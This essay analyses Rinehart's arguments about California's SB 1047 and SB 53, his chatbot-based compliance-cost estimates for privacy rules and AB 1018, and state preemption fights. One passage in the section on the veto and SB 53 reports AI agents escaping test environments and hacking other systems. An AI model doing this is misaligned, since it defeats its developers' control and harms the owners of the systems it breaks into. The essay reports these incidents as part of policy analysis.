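The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. By the estimates Rinehart used, GPT-4 had taken about a fifth of that and Google's Gemini Ultra about half, so the bill would first apply to the next generation of models. Before training such a model, a developer would have to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write and certify a safety protocol. The developer could not begin training if there was an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which meant weapons causing mass casualties, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage, crimes by the model itself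 on the same scale, or something comparably severe. The penalty could be 10 percent of the model's training cost for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million for a model that cost $100 million to train.

A second clause covered models trained with less computing power if they could be expected to match the large ones on common benchmarks. Rinehart predicted that each advance in the largest models would bring small, efficient models under the law. Alexander, who supported the bill, argued in *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* that the clause was probably the only workable approach, since any single named benchmark is too easy to game. By the time of Rinehart's second article, *California's SB 1047 Moves Closer to Changing the AI Landscape* (2024), legislators had replaced the clause with a requirement that the model also cost at least $100 million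 to train.

The new test protected small developers, and it would have protected more of them each year. If the price of computing halved, a model that had cost $100 million to train would cost $50 million, and the law would no longer cover it even though it was just as capable.

Rinehart grew more confident in his legal objections over the summer, though they gained little support. In May he wrote that the bill "might" conflict with the federal Stored Communications Act, relying on the technology lawyer Kevin Bankston. The bill required operators of large computing clusters to collect identifying information from customers, and the government generally needs a subpoena or court order to get such records. The objection is serious, but the conflict would depend on how the state gained access to the records. Alexander had skipped these rules because he thought nobody had much of an opinion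 on them.

By August, Rinehart thought the bill "likely" violated the act, the First Amendment and the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that bars states from discriminating against interstate trade or burdening it excessively. He gave no argument for the Commerce Clause claim and left it out in September. It was probably his weakest claim, because SB 1047 treated developers in every state alike, and in 2023 the Supreme Court had upheld a California pork law whose costs fell mostly on farmers in other states.

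He also wrote that mandating a "killswitch" inherently involves the First Amendment, and referred to First Amendment problems with "all AI regulation". He again relied on Villasenor for the killswitch claim, but Villasenor's argument was about using data to train models. A right to train a model doesn't obviously include a right to build one that nobody can turn off. A duty to protect weights from theft is even less related to anything Bernstein or Junger wanted to say.

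Alexander, drawing on the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's close reading of the bill, thought critics had misread several of its provisions. The shutdown requirement applied only to copies in the developer's possession, so a company could still release a model openly. The leading companies except Meta already ran safety tests similar to those the bill required, and he guessed the required tests would add less than 1 percent to the cost of training. But he conceded that it made little sense to ask developers to judge a model's dangers before training it.

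Rinehart answered that both men gave too little weight to how agencies behave. Alexander had written that a vague law could turn out excellent or terrible, depending on whether well-intentioned people or idiots interpreted it. Rinehart replied that well-intentioned officials also push at the limits of their authority, as the Food and Drug Administration did when it tried to regulate tobacco under its powers over "drugs" and "devices". He was particularly persuasive about a clause that made computing providers publish uniform prices. Mowshowitz had puzzled over the clause, part of which seemed to ban what was already illegal. Rinehart, who knew telecommunications law, recognised it as price regulation, and legislators eventually removed it.

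### The ten-trillion-dollar precaution

Much of SB 1047 depended on the word "reasonable", which Rinehart considered too vague. In September he quoted a reader's comment from Alexander's blog to show where it might lead. The commenter used the Learned Hand formula, a traditional test for negligence named after an American judge. It compares the cost of a precaution, *B*, with the chance of an accident without it, *P*, times the damage the accident would do, *L*. Someone who skips the precaution is negligent if

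*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose AI has a 10 percent chance (*P*) of destroying everything of value on earth. Even if that loss (*L*) is only $100 trillion, the commenter's figure for the global economy, *P* × *L* is $10 trillion, and the law would seem to require any precaution that costs less. Rinehart wrote, "Yes, it is absurd," and blamed the attempt to put such ideas into law.

The multiplication is right, but it applies only to a precaution that removes the entire risk. One that lowers the probability from 10 percent to 9.9 percent is worth $100 billion. The $10 trillion figure also comes almost entirely from the assumed 10 percent. For somebody who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million, eliminating it is worth $100 million, roughly the price of training one covered model. So the example shows that people who disagree about the danger will disagree about what is reasonable. It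 doesn't show that the standard is absurd, because spending $10 trillion would be sensible if it prevented a real one-in-ten chance of losing everything.

The commenter added that no court would hear such a case, since nobody would be left to sue. Lawsuits would concern smaller disasters, for which the formula gives ordinary answers. For example, if a security measure cuts the chance of a $500 million cyberattack by one percentage point, it is worth spending up to $5 million on it.

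The objection is also in tension with what Rinehart wrote in 2023. He and Chilson told NTIA that existing law, including liability for defective products, already held AI companies to account. American accident law relies heavily on judgments about reasonable care. If "reasonable" is too vague for SB 1047, it is hard to see why companies should accept it in the existing law he preferred.

### Existential risk and the cost of waiting

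Worry about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe, lay behind the bill. Rinehart described about a dozen conversations with people who shared this worry in *The Four Fault Lines in AI Policy* (5 August 2024). He was surprised that the worry motivated nearly all of them.

Rinehart also objected that they quoted probabilities of doom without defining doom. He cited the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who had written that a probability means nothing if the event is not well defined. The objection is fair, because such a number may cover anything from extinction to permanent dictatorship. It has less force against SB 1047, which defined most of its critical harms by type and gave two of them a dollar threshold.

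He also agreed with the economist Tyler Cowen, who had recommended "radical agnosticism" in an essay republished as *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023). Cowen argued that nobody foresaw what the printing press would do and nobody can foresee what AI will do, so every specific scenario, including extinction, is unlikely. Rinehart left out Cowen's next sentences, in which Cowen supported constructive work on making AI systems behave as intended and said he had funded some.

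Alexander had answered Cowen the year before, in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. He imagined astronomers spotting an alien starship 100 miles long on its way to Earth. Nobody would know what to expect, but they wouldn't conclude from this that all was well. Someone could list a hundred things the aliens might want and give each a 1 percent chance, but the result would depend on how they had divided up the possibilities. Alexander put the chance of extinction from AI at 33 percent.

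Alexander's reply shows that "it is unlikely" doesn't follow from "we can't predict this", but it doesn't establish 33 percent or any other figure. He also proposed that someone completely uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50 percent. That proposal has the same flaw he had just found in Cowen's argument, because the probability depends on how one divides up the possibilities.

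Rinehart's remaining argument was about the downside of delay. By his account, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that even a society indifferent to risk should favour caution, because it keeps options open. For example, a town that postpones a dam can still build it the next year, but can't recover a valley once it has been flooded. Rinehart then cited a 1994 book by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck for the point that waiting also means giving up returns in the meantime. He is right that advocates of precaution often forget this. But the book is best known for its argument that the standard rule for judging investments ignores the value of waiting when a decision is uncertain and hard to reverse.

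If waiting a year forgoes one year of AI's benefits, and a catastrophe would destroy the equivalent of 50 such years, waiting is worthwhile when it reduces the chance of catastrophe by more than 2 percentage points. If the catastrophe would destroy 1,000 years' worth, the threshold falls to 0.1 percentage points. The benefits lost to delay are therefore a good argument against waiting when waiting would teach us nothing or the danger is tiny. They can't be a general argument against waiting when the possible loss is irreversible, because the more there is to lose, the smaller the reduction in risk that justifies waiting.

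Rinehart went further, writing that if advanced AI reduces mortality, "we should be willing to bear even large existential risks". The trade makes some sense for people alive today, since a cure and a catastrophe both change their chance of dying. But it leaves out the people who would otherwise be born later, who are the main reason many people regard extinction as worse than an ordinary disaster. The argument also worked better against a pause than against SB 1047, which would have let companies keep training as long as they tested and secured their models.

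### The veto, SB 53 and the agents that got out

SB 1047 passed the Assembly by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. His main reason was nearly the opposite of Rinehart's. Newsom wrote that the bill, by covering only the largest and most expensive models, could give the public "a false sense of security", when smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. The $100 million test, which addressed Rinehart's concern about the bill's effect on small models, had made the bill more open to this criticism. Newsom also agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. Because of the veto, no court ruled on Rinehart's constitutional objections.

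A year later Newsom signed Wiener's narrower bill, SB 53. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. The law has no shutdown requirement and doesn't bar developers from training or releasing a model, so it leaves out much of what Rinehart attacked in 2024. But it covers the same kind of danger, and its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades its developer's control.

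In May 2024 Rinehart quoted with approval Dean Ball's description of such provisions as "the stuff of science fiction, codified in law". Ball was referring to models that commit crimes on their own and model weights that "escape" from data centres. In December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, got out of test environments and hacked other systems. LawAI, a legal research institute, and the CSIS Wadhwani AI Center have organised a discussion of recent containment failures of this kind.

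The first half of the charge is therefore weaker now. Breaking into someone else's computer is a crime when a person does it, and AI agents have now done it without being told to leave their test environments. The second half is stronger, since an agent that reaches other computers hasn't necessarily copied its own weights there, and neither disclosure indicates damage near SB 1047's $500 million threshold. But both incidents happened during testing, so a law that applied only to products on sale would not have covered them. This is why SB 1047's security and shutdown duties applied before training began.

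Rinehart had asked lawmakers to respond to "clearly established harms", and by the end of 2026 they had a documented example of the behaviour he had doubted. They could still accept another objection he made in September 2024, that the federal government should regulate these models instead of California if they are as dangerous as some people claim.

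## Estimating what AI rules cost, 2025 onwards

At AEI, Rinehart began estimating compliance costs in March 2025, first for proposed privacy rules in California and a federal reporting rule, and later that year for two state AI bills. He and Chilson had put no figures on costs or benefits in their 2023 comment.

### California's official estimate

The California Privacy Protection Agency had proposed two sets of duties that would affect companies using AI. A business whose handling of personal data posed a significant privacy risk would have to write a risk assessment. A business that used automated decision-making technology (ADMT), software that makes or shapes significant decisions about people, would have to tell those people beforehand and usually let them opt out. The rules covered decisions about loans, housing, education and jobs, so they would have applied to the hiring tool.

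The state's economists, whose work Rinehart used, estimated that a risk assessment would take a business 120 hours in the first year, or $6,768 at an average wage of $56.40 an hour. They didn't know how many of the 52,326 businesses under California's privacy act would need one, so they calculated first-year totals for a quarter, half and all of them. These were $89 million, $177 million and $354 million, which average $207 million. They expected each later year to cost 15 to 30 percent of that average, or $31 million to $62 million.

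For ADMT, they assumed 240 to 360 hours of a programmer's time at $91.14 an hour, or $21,874 to $32,810 per business. This produced an estimate of $835 million in the first year and $125 million to $250 million in each later year. They had asked people in the industry how long a risk assessment would take, but the ADMT hours were their own extrapolation, which Rinehart reasonably called "a little more opaque".

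Rinehart objected to averaging the three scenarios, arguing that if a rule is meant to apply to every business, the main estimate should assume that every business complies. He is right that the average of three arbitrary shares isn't a best guess. But the scenarios were about how many businesses the duties would apply to, and a company that makes no significant decisions with software doesn't have to send an ADMT notice. Rinehart's preferred estimate, which assumes that all 52,326 businesses would have to comply, is therefore an upper limit.

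He also thought the official wages were too low for small businesses, which would have to hire outsiders. He found market rates of $148 an hour for a cybersecurity consultant and $395 for a front-end engineer. At those rates, the risk assessment alone would cost $17,760.

### Ten-year totals

Rinehart then added up ten years of costs, discounting future ones by 2 percent a year because a dollar spent later is worth less today. His totals look about ten times too high.

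The official figures for risk assessments are $207 million in the first year and, at the low end, $31 million in each of the next nine, for a total of $486 million. At $62 million in each of those nine years, the total is $765 million. Discounting can only lower these totals, but Rinehart put the ten-year cost at $4.4 billion to $7 billion. His totals for the other scenarios also exceed the sum of the yearly costs. The recalculated figures below apply his 2 percent discount rate to every year after the first, and the last row uses 300 hours, the midpoint of the official range.

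| Ten-year cost | Rinehart's total | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments, average of scenarios | $4.4–7.0 billion | $0.46–0.71 billion |
| ADMT, average of scenarios | $18–28 billion | $1.9–2.9 billion |
| Risk assessments, every business | $7.6–12.0 billion | $0.79–1.2 billion |
| ADMT, every business | $31–49 billion | $3.2–4.9 billion |

The gap remains in every scenario. If all 52,326 businesses needed the full 360 hours for ADMT and then spent 30 percent of that every year, each would pay about $121,000 over the decade. Together they would pay $6.4 billion, roughly a third of Rinehart's lowest ADMT total. The California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) had estimated that the entire package, including cybersecurity audits, would cost $3.5 billion in the first year and $1 billion a year after that. That comes to $12.5 billion over ten years, well below his figure for ADMT alone.

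Rinehart's article had no correction as of July 2026, and its text does not explain the difference. The totals are all too high by nearly the same factor, so a single error, such as multiplying a ten-year sum by ten again, would explain all of them.

The same factor affects each of his estimates, so correcting for it lowers them all but leaves the ratios between them unchanged. In his preferred scenario, the estimate for the two sets of duties falls from $39–61 billion to about $4–6 billion, or $76,000 to $118,000 per business over a decade. That is a real expense for a small company, but much less striking than the original numbers, which Rinehart called "eye popping".

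### Three chatbots as compliance officers

Rinehart also wanted to know whether the official hours were realistic, so he asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to play a compliance officer at a regulated company and estimate how long it would take to comply with each rule.

Besides California's rules, he gave them one that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security had proposed under President Biden's executive order on AI. Companies with the most powerful models or computing clusters would have to report to the bureau every quarter. The bureau expected this to take 5,000 hours a year in total and to affect at most 15 companies, which works out to about 333 hours each. Three trade groups had told the bureau that 5,000 hours was far too low.

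| Hours per business | Official | ChatGPT | Claude | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment, first year | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 (with Grok) | 400–580 (with Claude) |
| Risk assessment, each later year | 18–36 | 40–150 | 150–240 (with Grok) | 150–240 (with Claude) |
| ADMT, first year | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–640 | 480–730 |
| Federal reporting, first year | 333 | 280 | 1,140 | 380 |

Rinehart concluded that the chatbots "consistently predicted much higher compliance costs", which suggested that officials were underestimating them. His results were more mixed. ChatGPT's range for a first risk assessment included the official figure, and its estimate for the federal rule was lower than the bureau's. In September, Rinehart described the March results more accurately, writing that the chatbots had usually come close to the official figures for the first year and differed mainly on the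 years after.

A business would spend 282 to 444 hours on risk assessments over ten years according to the official figures, and 1,750 to 2,740 hours, about six times as many, according to Claude's and Grok's estimates. More than three quarters of the hours in Claude's and Grok's estimates would come after the first year. Rinehart wrote that costs based on the two models' estimates were ten times higher than California's, but he compared their total for all 52,326 businesses with the average of California's three scenarios. The ratio is about six when both totals cover the same number of businesses.

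Later years are worth examining because companies change their software and retrain their staff, and an official who assumes that the second assessment takes a fifth as long as the first may be too hopeful. But three chatbots can't substitute for a sample of companies. They were trained on much of the same public text, including businesses' complaints about regulation, so similar answers could reflect a shared source. Rinehart also had no timesheets or invoices from companies that had complied with a similar rule.

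Rinehart took the idea from a 2024 study by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, who used language models to simulate 1,052 real people. They gave the models long interviews with those people and measured how well the simulated answers matched the real ones. Rinehart's test included no interviews and no comparison with real answers. He could have got a rough version of both by asking a few companies how long their existing assessments under other privacy laws had taken.

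Rinehart did have evidence that official estimates are unreliable. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 200 paperwork estimates. By his account, one was too low by as much as $270 million and another was too high by more than 12 million hours. The errors went in both directions, so they don't show that agencies systematically underestimate.

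Rinehart acknowledged much of this. He called all the estimates "heroic", offered the chatbots as a "gut check" and wrote that the costs might still be justified. But he didn't estimate the benefits, so the article can't show whether any of these rules would pass the cost-benefit test he and Chilson proposed in 2023.

### AB 1018

In September 2025 Rinehart applied a more elaborate version of the method to AB 1018, a California bill on automated decisions by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. According to the California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 1018* (2025), a service workers' union and the advocacy group TechEquity Action sponsored the bill, and the Assembly had passed it 50 to 16.

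The version Rinehart studied covered software that helps make decisions about jobs, housing, credit, health care, utilities and much else. Developers would have to assess their systems every year and submit to outside audits from 2030. Companies using the systems would have to tell people about them, hear appeals and often offer a human decision instead. The State Water Board warned that the definition might include its Excel workbooks. Rinehart had good reason to object to how much ordinary software the bill might cover, as he did with NTIA's definition in 2023.

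Rinehart put the cost at $2 million to $6 million per company over ten years. Four chatbots, now including Google's Gemini, estimated the hours and supplied their own wage rates. He noticed that Grok's rates were inconsistent. Its mix of staff works out at $79.50 an hour, but it used $70 and $65.

A larger problem is that the highest ten-year total doesn't fit the first-year costs. The totals run from $620,000, Gemini's lowest estimate for a company using a system, to $8.3 million, Claude's highest for a developer. Yet the highest first-year cost Rinehart reports is $132,000, also from Claude. He adds that the audits would nearly double Claude's estimate of developers' annual costs after 2030. Even a developer that paid twice the $132,000 in all ten years would spend only $2.6 million. It would have to spend about $900,000 every year to reach $8.3 million after discounting.

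Rinehart used the same discounting method as in March, and he probably repeated the same error. A tenth of $8.3 million is $830,000, or about $90,000 a year, which is plausible after a first year of $132,000. Most of his estimates would then fall between $200,000 and $600,000. In his example, a community bank gives up automated credit scoring rather than spend $3 million on compliance, and so lends less to people with little access to credit. The bank might well decide differently if the cost were $300,000.

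His totals for the whole economy are even weaker. Rinehart asked each chatbot which industries the bill would affect, matched the answers to state counts of businesses, and multiplied those counts by the estimated cost per business. Gemini listed 19 kinds of business, while Claude listed 92. Even when he assumed that only 5 percent of companies would have to comply, some totals reached trillions of dollars. He warned that they were "sure to be higher than actual impact" and said he didn't want to dwell on them, but he put them near the top of the article.

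The best evidence in the article comes from the state's fiscal analysis, which Rinehart quotes at length. UC Health, the University of California's hospital system, expected to spend $42 million initially and about $24 million a year after that. The state as a whole might spend hundreds of millions a year. Agencies have reasons to overestimate the cost of new work, but they know which systems they run. UC Health's figures also show how Rinehart's chatbot estimates, which assume a single automated system, could be too low for a large organisation.

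AB 1018 did not reach the governor in 2025. Bauer-Kahan made it a two-year bill in the last hours of the session, which gave her until 2026 to negotiate with Newsom and more than 70 opponents, LAist reported. The bill came back in August 2026 without the impact assessments and outside audits. Many of the remaining duties applied only when a decision went against someone, according to *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026), a statement by the Orange County Business Council, which still opposed the bill. The changes removed much of the work Rinehart had asked the chatbots to price. FastDemocracy's *Automated decision systems* shows the Senate moving the bill to the stage before a final vote on 30 August 2026, but lists nothing after that. Without a final vote, the bill would have died when the session closed.

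### Who used the numbers

The writer Brian Chau recommended the March article in his newsletter, From the New World, and quoted his own City Journal piece. Chau wrote that Rinehart had found "up to 1,140 compliance hours per business" for the federal reporting rule. He then imagined dozens of such rules "applying to tens of thousands of companies" and adding up to billion-dollar compliance industries.

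The quotation is accurate, but 1,140 hours was Claude's estimate, three times Grok's and four times ChatGPT's, for a rule that would have covered at most 15 companies. If all 15 spent that long, the total would be 17,100 hours, or about $1.7 million at the $100.61 an hour that California's economists allowed for lawyers. Some of the richest companies in the world would share that cost. Chau took his hours from that rule, not from California's rules, which do reach tens of thousands of businesses.

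On 18 November 2025, Rinehart presented some of the estimates to Congress in testimony before the Joint Economic Committee. His statement, *Gains, Frictions, and Skill Equalization* (Rinehart 2025), was mostly about AI and work. He said that generative AI tends to help less skilled workers most. In one study, customer support agents with an AI assistant resolved 14 percent more issues an hour on average, and novices about 34 percent more. He argued that badly designed state laws were the biggest risk to such progress.

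Rinehart's testimony does not include the March totals, but it repeats the figure of $2 million to $6 million for AB 1018 without the warnings that accompanied it in September. He also repeated the chatbots' estimate that New York's RAISE Act, a bill on the most advanced models, would take a company 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, which he described as effectively a full-time employee. One more employee is a very small expense for a company that trains such models.

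Rinehart asked Congress to consider a pilot project in which its budget office would use language models to estimate compliance costs. That could be useful if the office published its calculations and later compared its estimates with what companies spent. Somebody would also have to check the multiplication, since the error in the March totals stayed in a published article for more than a year.

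Rinehart's record of influence is modest. No citation of his estimates in a state hearing has surfaced. Others reached similar conclusions, though not necessarily from his work. In a Cato Institute paper, *Opportunity Costs of State and Local AI Regulation*, Levine (2025) used research on regulation and innovation to argue for restraint by the states. The Orange County Business Council complained of compliance costs and a patchwork of state laws without citing his estimates.

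### The final rules in California

By the time Rinehart published his AB 1018 article, California had made its privacy rules much cheaper. In May 2025 the California Privacy Protection Agency released a revised draft that it expected to cut businesses' first-year costs by about $2.25 billion, or 64 percent, the National Law Review (2025) reported. The agency dropped behavioural advertising as a reason for a risk assessment and cut the estimated hours by 10 percent, which would bring them to 108. It also narrowed ADMT to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*. A recruiter who treats the hiring tool's score as one consideration among several could now fall outside the ADMT rules.

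The California Privacy Protection Agency's board adopted the rules on 24 July 2025, and they took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology*. Mondaq's *CPPA Adopts ADMT, Cybersecurity and Risk Assessment Regulations* gives 1 January 2027 as the start date for the duties on automated decisionmaking technology, so no company has yet had to comply with the rule for which Rinehart gave his largest totals.

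The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* puts the final cost of the whole package at $4.8 billion over ten years and the benefits at $282 billion. The benefit estimate deserves as much suspicion as Rinehart's cost estimates. The only benefit the agency says it quantified is a reduction in cybercrime, which would rise from $1 billion in 2028 to $111 billion in 2037. That may justify cybersecurity audits, but it is very little evidence of the value of telling a job applicant that software rejected her. The statement also puts the cost of a less stringent alternative at $7.8 billion, more than that of the rules themselves, presumably because the agency updated its figures only for the rules.

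The proposed federal reporting rule was meant to carry out Biden's order, which President Trump had revoked on 20 January 2025, two months before Rinehart's article.

### Colorado and the fight over preemption

Rinehart mainly asked Congress for narrow preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. His chief example was Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which required developers and users of high-risk systems to guard against discrimination. Colorado first expected to implement the act within existing budgets. Rinehart tracked the estimated cost as it rose to nearly $650,000 a year and then to between $2.5 million and $5 million. Governor Jared Polis, who had signed the law with misgivings, thought the cost might reach $6 million.

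These are costs to state governments, like the $3 million or more that Rinehart cited for a Connecticut bill. They show that legislators voted without knowing what the law would cost to run, but they don't show what it would cost a business. Colorado postponed its law in 2025 and replaced it in 2026, so Rinehart was right that the original was in trouble.

The case for preemption depends on how much more a company that already obeys California's rules must spend to obey Colorado's. Rinehart hasn't estimated this. His articles estimate the cost of one law at a time. If the second assessment is mostly a copy of the first, complying with fifty state laws costs much less than fifty times the cost of complying with one. California's final rules let a business reuse a risk assessment it wrote for another state if it adds whatever is missing, and the California Privacy Protection Agency used Colorado's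 privacy rules as its example. But when states define a covered decision differently or require different appeals, a company may have to build a separate process for each state, which would make the patchwork Rinehart describes expensive.

Congress had already considered a much broader measure, a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules. The Senate struck it from a budget bill in 2025, a decision that the Washington Examiner's *The high price of regulating AI* lamented, calling fragmented regulation "a tax on experimentation". Four months later, Rinehart told the committee that the cost of complying with many state laws was "an invisible tax". In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the task force would have to persuade judges that each law conflicted with federal law or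 the Constitution.

States kept passing AI laws. On 10 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 1119, which makes operators of companion chatbots assess the risks to children and undergo independent safety audits (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, 2026). The legislature had also passed a bill to stop employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire workers. Newsom announced more new AI laws on 30 September. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) described the "growing tension" in American AI governance that those weeks had illustrated.
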